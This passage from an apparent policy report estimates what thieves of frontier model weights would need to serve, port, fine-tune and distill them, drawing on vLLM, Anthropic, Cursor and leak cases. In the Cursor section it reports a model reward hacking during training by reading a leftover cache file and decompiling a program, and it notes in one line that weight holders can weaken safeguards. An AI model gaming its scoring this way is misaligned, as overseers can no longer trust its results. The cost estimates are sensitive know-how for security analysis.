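An engineer's account in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows what can go wrong even with the official files and good public software. On the first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, the model produced only 218 valid tool calls, 17 per cent of what Moonshot's own service achieved. The engineer traced the failures to three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead of answering it.
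- When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a different data type, and the template then inserted stray code into the conversation.
- vLLM discarded usable tool calls if their labels departed slightly from Kimi's format. The model tended to write such labels after seeing similar ones earlier in the conversation.

None of these faults involved the weights. Moonshot's own service avoided the third by rewriting old labels before passing them to the model, a step the engineer's setup lacked. Moonshot's staff explained this and corrected the template.

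After the corrections, the model made 1,007 valid calls (the article also gives the figure as 971), but 318 were still invalid. In many of these, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was no longer available. Moonshot's service prevents this with a program called an Enforcer, which stops the model from naming any tool that isn't on the current list, but vLLM had no equivalent. A thief who copied only the weights of a model like this would get a noticeably worse agent than the developer's customers have, and might blame the model rather than the missing software.

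Moonshot AI has since made such faults easier to find. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with Kimi K2.6, describes six tests that cover tool calls, images, long answers and programming. One test is designed to reveal faults that appear only in long outputs, such as errors in the KV cache. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours, so any laboratory able to run the model could also run the tests. Moonshot found that many earlier complaints came from people using the wrong settings for how randomly the model picks its next token.

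The tests depend on knowing what the right results are. A thief with an unreleased model would have no published scores or public service to compare it with, and would have to guess how good it should be.

### Three faults in Anthropic's service

Developers also make mistakes when serving their own models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

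| Fault | Cause | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | An error in routing, which a later change to load balancing made worse | 5 August to 4 September; the fix reached the last cloud platform on 18 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters in answers | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code |
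| The likeliest next token went missing | A compiler bug on TPUs, which new code exposed | 25 August to 12 September | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models |

The hardest bug to find was in the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for a particular chip. On TPUs, some steps of the calculation used more precise numbers than others, so parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. This error occurred only with certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, and could appear or disappear when engineers switched on debugging tools.

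Users began complaining about the decline in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

A laboratory that ran a stolen model in secret would have far fewer users to notice such faults, so the faults might last much longer. But its service would also be simpler. Anthropic serves millions of people on three families of chips and through several cloud platforms. Two of the three faults affected only TPUs, and the routing fault arose because Anthropic kept separate servers for very long conversations. Most requests to Claude still worked normally. Such faults would lower the quality of a thief's copy, perhaps without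 the thief knowing, but wouldn't make it useless.

### Moving a model to different chips

Any chip with enough memory can hold a model's weights, but the code that does the calculations is much less portable. For the operations that take the most time, engineers write kernels, small programs tuned to the memory and arithmetic units of one type of chip. Nvidia's chips use the CUDA software platform, AMD's use ROCm and Huawei's use CANN. A model with an unusual design may need new kernels on each platform. It may also store its weights in a number format that some chips or programs can't handle.

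DeepSeek V4 allowed an unusually clear comparison because it had a new design and DeepSeek published it for everyone on the same day, 24 April 2026. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked its performance for SemiAnalysis. They relied on Huawei's documentation and measurements for Huawei's chips, and ran the other tests themselves on V4 Pro, the larger version, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

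| Chips and software | At release | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, with vLLM or SGLang (another free serving program) | Worked without major problems | About 1.7 times the output on B200 chips after six weeks |
| Nvidia, with Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM | Refused to run, then produced corrupted text | Fixed after more than a week |
| AMD MI355X | 1 to 2 tokens a second per user | More than 100 times the output after about a month |
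| Huawei Ascend 950 | Worked, after months of preparation | |

AMD's chips ran DeepSeek's model slowly at first because the software used generic code for most of the calculations and couldn't use the format DeepSeek had stored the weights in. AMD's engineers then wrote optimized kernels, one operation at a time. The first revision brought the largest percentage gain. A laboratory moving a stolen model to new chips might get a barely usable version quickly and an efficient one some weeks later, if its engineers were as good as AMD's.

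Nvidia had a more basic problem. The code in TensorRT-LLM fixed one of the model's dimensions at 4,096, its size in V4 Flash, the smaller version, but in V4 Pro it was 7,168. A check detected the mismatch and stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without adding support for the larger size, so the program ran but produced nonsense. SemiAnalysis eventually diagnosed the fault and supplied the correction. Nvidia had this trouble even though it had made both the chips and the software, and DeepSeek had published the model's dimensions.

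### DeepSeek V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei's chips could run DeepSeek V4 on its first day because engineers had done much of the adaptation beforehand. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) cites a report by *The Information* that DeepSeek spent months working with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer to rewrite parts of the model's code. In a later Reuters story, Baptista writes that DeepSeek had given Huawei early access to the model but denied it to American chipmakers. Shan and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's Ascend chips in mind.

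It is less certain how long this work delayed the release. The newsletter aiproem, in *Part 1*, repeats a claim from people in Chinese AI circles that DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make it run properly on Huawei's chips, but adds "if true". Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* reports a similar explanation from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, which has reason to present a late product as a step towards national self-reliance. The reports agree that the adaptation took months, though they may all come from the same few people. The delay could also be shorter than the work, since engineers can adapt a model to new chips while their colleagues finish other parts.

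Hours after DeepSeek released V4, Huawei said its whole range of Ascend supernodes, which link many chips together, supported the model. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that this support covered the new 950PR and 950DT chips. According to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek served part of its own traffic on Huawei hardware from the first day. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1 a year earlier, only Nvidia's software worked immediately.

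Huawei's limited chip production constrained DeepSeek's V4 Pro service even after engineers had solved the technical problems. DeepSeek charged up to twelve times as much for V4 Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash because it was short of advanced chips, and it expected the price to fall once Huawei delivered more Ascend 950 systems later in the year.

Whether DeepSeek also trained V4 on Huawei chips is disputed. Huawei said its chips did part of the training for V4 Flash, the smaller version. Baptista points out that DeepSeek did not say which chips it had used, although it had trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips, despite export controls, but Reuters couldn't establish how the official knew. Both claims could be true, since Huawei claimed only part of the training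 of V4 Flash.

An earlier failure suggests that training on Ascend chips is much harder than inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* summarises a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips in 2025, after regulators had encouraged it to switch from Nvidia, but couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and small numerical errors can accumulate as the weights change. During inference the weights stay fixed, and the operator can restart a copy of the model if it crashes. A thief who only wanted to run a stolen model would need only inference, which Huawei and DeepSeek have shown they can do on these chips.

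A stolen American model would probably be harder to run on Ascend chips than V4 was, because V4's developer took part in the work and could change the design to suit the hardware. A thief could change the design only by retraining parts of the model, which would require many more chips and risk making it worse. If the stolen model resembled published designs, the thief could reuse kernels that Huawei has already written for Chinese models, but any new kinds of layer would need new kernels.

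A model built for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips could need similar work even if the thief owned Nvidia chips, because the developer's code would rely on compilers and kernels for hardware the thief doesn't have. Google and Amazon rent out these chips, but a thief would probably not want to run a stolen model on an American company's machines. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia chips, and says that each needs its own optimisations. For Trainium, its engineers wrote low-level kernels and contributed to Amazon's software, according to aiproem. A thief who stole Claude's weights and the Nvidia version of its serving code would avoid most of this work on Nvidia chips, but a developer that used only TPUs might have no Nvidia version to steal.

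### Help that a thief would lack, and help that anyone can get

The developer of an open-weight model usually publishes code, a tokenizer, a chat template and recommended settings along with the weights, and sometimes answers providers' questions or corrects mistakes. Moonshot AI also gives providers test versions of its models before release and works with the people who maintain the public serving programs. A thief might have none of this help, which is the main reason comparisons between providers understate how hard it would be to serve a stolen model. They understate it less if the thief also took the serving code and internal documents.

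The comparisons also leave out anyone who tried to serve a model and gave up. Nearly all the companies compared are in the business of running models, so the results are a fair guide to what a rival firm or a state-backed lab could do, but not to what a group of five criminals could. However, commercial providers compress models and shorten answers because they compete on price, while a thief with a few valuable tasks could accept slow, expensive answers at full quality.

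Public serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang would spare any of these thieves much of the work of running a stolen model, and for some models they come with tested instructions. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a ready-made configuration for Moonshot's next model, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and a command for starting it on two H200 servers. vLLM's developers had verified the configuration on three types of Nvidia chip and one from AMD, but they still rated the setup as "hard". Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* lists 11 providers that offer the model.

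A thief could start from such a recipe if the stolen model had a similar design. They would have to convert the tensors' names and formats, write code for any unfamiliar layers and test the result. An experienced team might need days for a conventional design on Nvidia chips, and weeks or months for a new design on unfamiliar chips. These are rough guesses based on cases where the engineers had the developer's documentation.

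AI coding assistants should shorten this further, though nobody measured by how much in these cases. They are likely to be most useful for writing kernels, because engineers can automatically check a new kernel's results against those of a slow, generic version of the same calculation. They would be less useful for problems like those at Anthropic, where the engineers had no test that reliably separated a faulty system from a working one. An assistant could also guide inexperienced people through a public recipe, but these users might not realise that the model was giving worse answers than it should.

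Once the stolen model ran at all, a small team might use it to write better kernels. V4 Pro ran at two tokens a second on AMD's chips at release. At that speed, a model takes about eight minutes to write a thousand tokens of code, which is far too slow for customers but could be enough for the team.

A thief can also steal the know-how. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI infrastructure in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. The files described Google's TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the software that coordinates thousands of them to train and run large models. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets.

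The charges concerned infrastructure, not model weights. The verdict doesn't establish that anyone in China built a working system from the files, and documents about TPUs would be of limited use to a company that had to buy other chips. But one employee collected much of the material that a weight file doesn't contain. An intelligence service that obtained both the weights and such material could give its engineers something closer to what companies serving open-weight models receive, though the engineers couldn't ask the developer's staff for help.

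## Evidence on adapting and extending another developer's model

A thief who gets a stolen model running has to train it further to make it better or more specialised than the developer's version. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from companies that have done it legally with open-weight models. The work ranges from a half-hour job on a rented service to a project that, by the company's own account, used about three times as much computing power as training the original model.

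### Light fine-tuning

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines published the weights of its first model, Inkling, which has 975 billion weights and uses 41 billion of them per token. To show how easily customers could adapt it, the company asked Inkling to fine-tune itself to never use the letter "e". The model wrote a training program, ran it on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, and tested the result. The program updated the model 96 times and finished in about 27 minutes. Judging by the published code, Inkling also produced the training examples, and a short function rejected any that contained an "e".

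This is about as easy as fine-tuning gets, because a few lines of code can find a stray "e". Judging whether a model has become better at interpreting radar data takes a specialist. A thief would also have to build the training system that Tinker provides, since they could hardly use an American company's service.

Many thieves could afford the hardware for light fine-tuning. Inkling takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) recommends 16 H200 chips to run that version. LoRA, a common light fine-tuning method, trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it needs only somewhat more memory than running the model. At $2.05 per chip-hour, renting 16 H200s costs less than $800 a day.

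Adjusting every weight requires much more memory. In a common setup, the chips hold 16 bytes for each weight: 2 for the weight itself, 2 for the direction in which to change it, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the optimizer's two running averages. The example model with 1 trillion weights would need 16 terabytes, or at least 15 servers with a total of 120 H200s. These would cost about $6,000 a day. A criminal group with someone who could operate them might be able to afford that for a week or two.

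Someone who holds the weights can also weaken the safeguards that the developer trained into a model.

### Reinforcement learning for agents

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to imitate them. To make a better agent, developers usually give the model a task, have it make several attempts, score each one and adjust the weights so that the better attempts become more likely.

This training uses a lot of computing power because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from. Thinking Machines collected more than 30 million attempts for Inkling, according to Raschka, who writes about the design of language models. If each attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the same training would take roughly 110,000 H100-hours for the example model, or four to five days on 1,000 chips. This assumes that the chips update the weights at 40 per cent of their peak speed and generate text as fast as DeepSeek's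 did. Attempts at programming tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At an average of 100,000 tokens, the same number of attempts would take about six weeks on 1,000 chips. A narrow skill might need only a small fraction of that.

The thief would also need tasks, a way to score the model's attempts and somewhere safe to run them. Cursor, an American company that makes a programming assistant, described its setup in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). Each attempt runs in its own virtual machine with a complete development environment, including a browser. Cursor's system can start more than 500 of these machines a second in one cluster and manage hundreds of thousands at a time. Cursor also runs a copy of its product's servers so that the model trains with the same tools it will use for customers. Cursor never trains the model on the same task twice,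 so it needs a constant supply of new tasks.

Scoring the attempts is difficult because a model may find a way to score well without doing the work. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a later model, explains how the company creates tasks by deleting a feature from a program and asking the model to restore it. Existing tests then check whether the feature works. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out part of the deleted code from it. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the missing part. Cursor used other AI agents to catch such tricks. A thief who failed to notice them would be rewarding the model for cheating during training.

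Training can also fail for numerical reasons. In a mixture-of-experts model, tiny rounding differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights can send a token to different experts, so the update no longer matches what the model did. To prevent this, Cursor records which experts handled each token and uses the same ones during the update. It also found that a faster but less exact method of division ruined training after about a hundred updates. Cursor published both findings, so other teams can avoid these problems, but an inexperienced team would probably run into other numerical problems.

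Cursor used chips at several sites in the United States and Europe to generate attempts. It sent each site only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes per update, instead of the whole model. A laboratory with scattered chips could do the same, although every extra site would hold another copy of the stolen weights. The chips that update the weights still need fast connections to one another.

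Public tools make smaller projects easier. Hugging Face trained Inkling on agent tasks with Tinker and a free library of environments, and published the code, which thieves can copy. Fireworks AI, an American cloud company, has offered selected customers a service for this kind of training on every weight of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model that Cursor used. Thieves can't easily become customers of that service.

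### How Cursor built Composer 2 on a Chinese model

Cursor launched its programming model Composer 2 on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Dataconomy reports that a user noticed Kimi's name in the model's identifier. Cursor then confirmed that Kimi was the base, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) and said Cursor had access through Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership, so no theft was involved.

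Cursor could choose its starting model, which a thief usually can't. It compared Kimi K2.5 with two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5. Kimi scored 83.2 per cent on questions about programming libraries, compared with 68.9 per cent for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek was better at predicting Cursor's own code. Cursor chose Kimi partly because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. It ignored how well the models already worked as agents, because reinforcement learning can change that drastically.

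In the first stage, Cursor continued training the model on a large collection of text, most of it code. It did most of this training with passages of 32,000 tokens, then used passages of up to 256,000 and finished with examples of specific programming tasks. The second stage was reinforcement learning. In an experiment with a much smaller model, Cursor found that more training in the first stage led to better results after the second, so a thief who skipped the first stage would probably get worse results.

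Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model came from the base. Cursor would then have added about three times as much as Moonshot had spent. Cursor hasn't published totals, but the ratio allows a rough estimate. According to *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15 trillion tokens and then trained it on about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token:

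6 × 32 billion weights × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Three times that is about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would need 12 million hours, which would cost around $24 million at $2 an hour. The 18,000 H100 equivalents that a large Chinese company might be able to spare could finish in four weeks. A laboratory with 2,000 chips, about as many as DeepSeek used to serve its models in early 2025, would need more than eight months.

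This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Robinson didn't define what he was counting. If his figure of one quarter covered only the second 15 trillion tokens, Cursor's share would be half as large. The share could also be larger, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does.

The gains depended heavily on the test. Cursor's report gives these scores:

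| Test | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 improved most on CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers. It beat Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2, and came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, it scored less than one point higher than Moonshot had reported for Kimi. Cursor wrote CursorBench and trained the model in the same setting that the test uses, so the large gain partly reflects how closely the training matched the test. Cursor argues that this match is the goal, since public tests involve much smaller code changes than its customers need.

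Cursor also measured how often at least one of several attempts at a task succeeded, and this rate rose along with the average score during reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new solutions as well as using familiar ones more reliably. If he is right, a thief could train a stolen model to surpass what its developer had achieved, at least in one field.

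Continued training on a smaller scale takes much less compute. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a model for agents whose developers used about 500 billion tokens in the first stage of further training. The data included real software faults and the changes that fixed them. Training the example model on that many tokens would take about 100,000 H100-hours, or four days on 1,000 chips. Finding that much suitable data might take longer than training on it.

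The table summarises what each kind of work requires. Cursor's report lists 54 contributors. The other staff figures are guesses, made on the assumption that the staff have done similar work before.

| Work | Computing power | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | 16 to 120 H200s for hours or days | Hundreds or thousands of good examples | One or two engineers and someone who can judge the results |
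| Reinforcement learning for agents | 100,000 to 1 million H100-hours for a broad set of skills | A large supply of tasks that software can score, and machines to attempt them on | Perhaps 10 to 30 |
| Continued training on Composer 2's scale | Around 10 million H100-hours | Probably hundreds of billions of tokens or more, plus the tasks and machines above | About 50 |

### What a thief would miss most

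Several things that a weight file leaves out could matter for continued training, but Cursor's experience suggests that some are easy to do without.

The **optimizer state** probably matters least. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with an optimizer called MuonClip, while Cursor used AdamW for Composer 2's continued training. The two optimizers store different data, so Cursor is very unlikely to have reused Moonshot's.

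A thief could probably also do without the base model, which is the version that exists before the developer tunes it to follow instructions and act as an agent. Moonshot published only the tuned version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor says that Composer 2 and 2.5 both started from Moonshot's open checkpoint, so it apparently made large gains by training an already tuned model further. The partnership may have given Cursor something beyond that checkpoint, though neither company has said so. Composer might also have turned out better, or needed less training, if Cursor had started from the base model, but Cursor hasn't published a comparison.

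It's less clear how much a thief would lose without the original training data. Long training on code can make a model worse at other tasks, and developers usually guard against this by mixing in some of the original data. Cursor reported only programming results for Composer 2, so its report doesn't show whether the model got worse at subjects such as history or Portuguese. Such losses might not matter to a thief who wanted a specialised tool, but one who wanted a better general model would have to assemble a broad dataset from public sources and the stolen model's own output.

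Adding a new skill late can also be less effective than including it from the start. Moonshot tested this with images, keeping the total amounts of text and image data the same. A model that first received images after 80 per cent of its training scored 39.0 on visual reasoning and 43.1 on text knowledge, compared with 43.8 and 45.5 for one trained on images from the start. These losses are small for a thief who has saved the cost of the original training, though the results might differ for a language or a scientific field.

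Training environments look like the most serious gap for a thief. For these, Cursor could draw on a product that many programmers use, its engineers' real work and the system it had already built to run customers' agents. A stolen model has been trained in such environments but doesn't come with them. For programming, a thief could make substitutes from public software that comes with tests, much as Cursor did by deleting features. Fewer ready-made tests exist for work such as planning a military operation, where the outcome may take months to appear and experts may disagree about it.

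### What Inkling took from Kimi

Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, so it contains none of Kimi K2.5's weights. But Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by Kimi and other open models in the final phase of training. Raschka adds that the company used this data for the first round of fine-tuning, before the reinforcement learning that took most of the remaining computing power.

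In Thinking Machines' own comparison, Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5 in reasoning and did better at some agent tasks. It scored 29.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with Kimi's 29.4, and 63.8 per cent on a version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 51.3. Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.6 beat Inkling on both. Thinking Machines hasn't said how much worse Inkling would have been without Kimi's answers. Inkling went on to make 30 million practice attempts, so those answers may mainly have saved time at the start.

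Axios presented this as an intriguing detail. Moonshot had published Kimi for others to use, whereas American developers object when competitors do much the same with their closed models.

### The distillation campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on its answers. Anthropic later accused Alibaba too.

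The most detailed public analysis is CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026). It cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS writes that even a third of the tokens in the exchanges would exceed this by orders of magnitude, but on these figures a third would be about 8 to 21 times as much.

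Rivals can train a model to imitate the stronger model's answers, or the reasoning behind them if they can get the service to reveal it. They can also have the stronger model remove errors from training data. In reinforcement learning, it can judge attempts that simple software can't, for example by checking whether a large program still works after a model has translated it into another programming language.

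The campaigns are good evidence that the developers behind them can learn from another developer's model and apply what they learn. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch could benefit MiniMax only if it already had people and systems ready to turn the new model's answers into training data. Developers with that capacity would also have a use for stolen weights.

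It is less clear how much the Chinese models gained. CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for such competitive firms to run these campaigns without benefiting from them. But collecting answers costs much less than training a model, so even a modest improvement could justify it. CNAS also cites remarks by two Chinese researchers about their industry's reliance on such shortcuts, and notes that few Chinese companies sell expert-written data and training environments. The shortage of suppliers suggests that Chinese developers need another source, although they could also make the material themselves.

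CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can measure the effect directly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either, because Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which may be the easiest skills to copy but are also the ones a company short of chips would work on first.

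Anthropic based its accusations on account records that outsiders can't inspect, and it competes with all the companies it named. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns. Google described one that used more than 100,000 prompts but didn't say who was behind it.

The US government has sided with the developers. In April 2026 the White House said in a memorandum that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distill American models. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory.

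### What weights add to outputs

Rivals can already learn a lot from a model's answers, so the extra value of stealing its weights depends on what the answers can't provide.

| | Answers from a public service | A copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate use | Only through the service, until the rival has trained its own model | As soon as the copy runs |
| Amount of training data | As much as the rival can collect before the developer blocks it | As much as the rival's chips can generate |
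| Detail | The text, and perhaps some of the reasoning | All the reasoning, and the score of every possible next token |
| Unreleased models | No access | Full access, if the thief took one |
| Chips that generate the answers | The developer's | The rival's |
| New versions | Available on release | Only through another theft |

The biggest difference between stealing a model's weights and distilling the model is that stolen weights are useful straight away. Distillation requires more training and gives the rival's own model only some of the original's abilities. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while the smaller models with 32 billion and 1.5 billion weights scored 62.1 and 33.8 per cent respectively.

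A thief with few chips might still accept the weaker performance of a smaller copy. R1 has 671 billion weights, so the 32-billion-weight version needs about a twentieth of the memory. The thief could make such a copy from a stolen model without paying for access or risking blocked accounts.

Producing the training data would also be cheap for a large laboratory. Generating 150 to 400 billion tokens would cost about $80,000 to $210,000 at the 52 cents per million that DeepSeek achieved with its own models. A frontier model might cost several times more to run, but a company that trains models could still easily afford it. The five-session server described earlier would take more than 30 years to generate 150 billion tokens.

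Each token of a model's output is more informative to train on when it comes with the scores for all the possible next tokens, because these show how likely the model rated each alternative. Cursor used its own model's scores to train extra layers that make Composer 2 faster. Hugging Face describes a method for matching scores across different tokenizers, so the rival's model doesn't need to use the same one. How much training on full scores would improve a frontier model is unknown, because developers who collect answers from a closed service rarely get those scores and so have little to compare.

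Collecting a model's answers has two advantages over stealing its weights. The victim's chips generate the answers, which CNAS considers important for Chinese developers because it leaves their limited computing power free for other work. A rival that kept evading the blocks could also learn from each new release, whereas stolen weights would not be updated. A state-backed lab would probably want both, using the stolen weights as a tool and the public service to follow later improvements.

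Stolen weights are most valuable when the developer keeps its best model private, because outsiders can't distill a model they have no access to. Epoch AI lists keeping models private as one way leading developers could make it harder for others to catch up.

### Whether a stolen model helps to build the next one

A thief who copies a model doesn't learn how to train one, and so might fall behind again as soon as the victim releases a successor.

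Epoch AI's study of how followers catch up supports this, with some qualifications. It cites Anthropic's 2025 spending on computing power, which was more than ten times that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or learning from the leaders' models.

Followers benefit most from learning from the leaders' models. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold, and calls the evidence patchy. Followers would still need their own training environments and reinforcement learning. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy what works.

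Stolen weights would save a follower more than distillation does, since the follower could skip the original training. But the saving shrinks with each generation. Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. If the comparison is with Composer 2, the computing power behind Kimi K2.5 would equal only about 2.5 per cent of the new model's total. An old model's weights would save very little on a project of that size, and using them would tie the new model to the old one's size and design.

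The leaders' methods also spread without theft. Epoch AI mentions that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. In both cases the followers knew the result was possible and had some public information about it. With a stolen model, they could also examine its design and see exactly how it reasons. They would still have to test their guesses and then complete a training run, which might take three months, while the leader kept advancing.

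A stolen model could help with that work if it's good enough at research. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the benefit of AI to its developers' own research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. According to CNAS, MiniMax already claims that one of its models assisted in its own training. A laboratory with a stolen copy could use the same model for research as the victim. The victim would have more chips and soon a better version, so the gap might still widen, but the thief would no longer depend entirely on its own staff's knowledge of training.

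People also learn by extending a model. Cursor built Composer 2 and 2.5 on Kimi, and in the process developed data, training software and environments that it can now use for a model of its own. A state-backed lab that spent a year improving a stolen model could gain similar experience, most of it from its own failed experiments.

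## Case reports on leaked models, criminal groups and weaker states

A small criminal group or a weaker state would have far fewer resources than Cursor, which had skilled engineers, plenty of chips and a lawful copy of the model it extended. Evidence on what these groups and states could do with stolen weights comes from three leaked models, security companies that track how hackers use AI, and tests of how far a model can get in a single attack. They could probably run a stolen model on a small scale, but most hackers have so far found it easier to use someone else's AI service.

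### NovelAI, LLaMA and miqu

The American company NovelAI launched an AI image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, someone broke into its code repository and took the trained models. According to a TechCrunch article in the AI Incident Database, they were custom versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model that could run on off-the-shelf hardware. An image model of that time took up about 4 gigabytes, according to a remark quoted in Willison (2022). People who already used Stable Diffusion could probably run the leaked version at once, on the same graphics cards and with much the same software.

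Hobbyists fine-tuned NovelAI's model and blended its weights with those of other models. The resulting models reportedly became the basis of most free anime-style image models of that generation. Blending also makes it hard to tell where a model came from. In May 2023 an anonymous user warned on the page of a downloadable image model that people who shared or used pirated copies could be liable (stopleakedmodel, 2023, *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*).

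Meta announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials. About a week later, someone posted them in a thread for chatbot enthusiasts on the message board 4chan, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the post to 3 March and adds that several AI researchers downloaded the files. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public.

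gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that by 4 March a user had loaded the smallest version, with 7 billion weights, into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. A week later, Willison (2023), in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, described running it on his laptop. He used a free program by Georgi Gerganov that compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, or about 4 gigabytes. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* adds that the 13-billion-weight version also worked. Meta claimed that this version beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on most benchmarks. Gerganov had already written a similar program for OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and such related experience makes outside technology easier to absorb.

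LLaMA was only a base model, but Stanford researchers soon fine-tuned it to follow instructions and named the result Alpaca. They withheld Alpaca's weights while they discussed them with Meta. *Runaway LLaMA* calls this ironic, since bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright.

In January 2024 a model called miqu appeared on 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, VentureBeat reports. The copy was compressed and carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it. Mistral had built the model on Meta's openly released Llama 2 and considered it old, but users found that it equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most tests. In one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder.

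All three models were small enough for a hobbyist's computer. Today's largest models are not.

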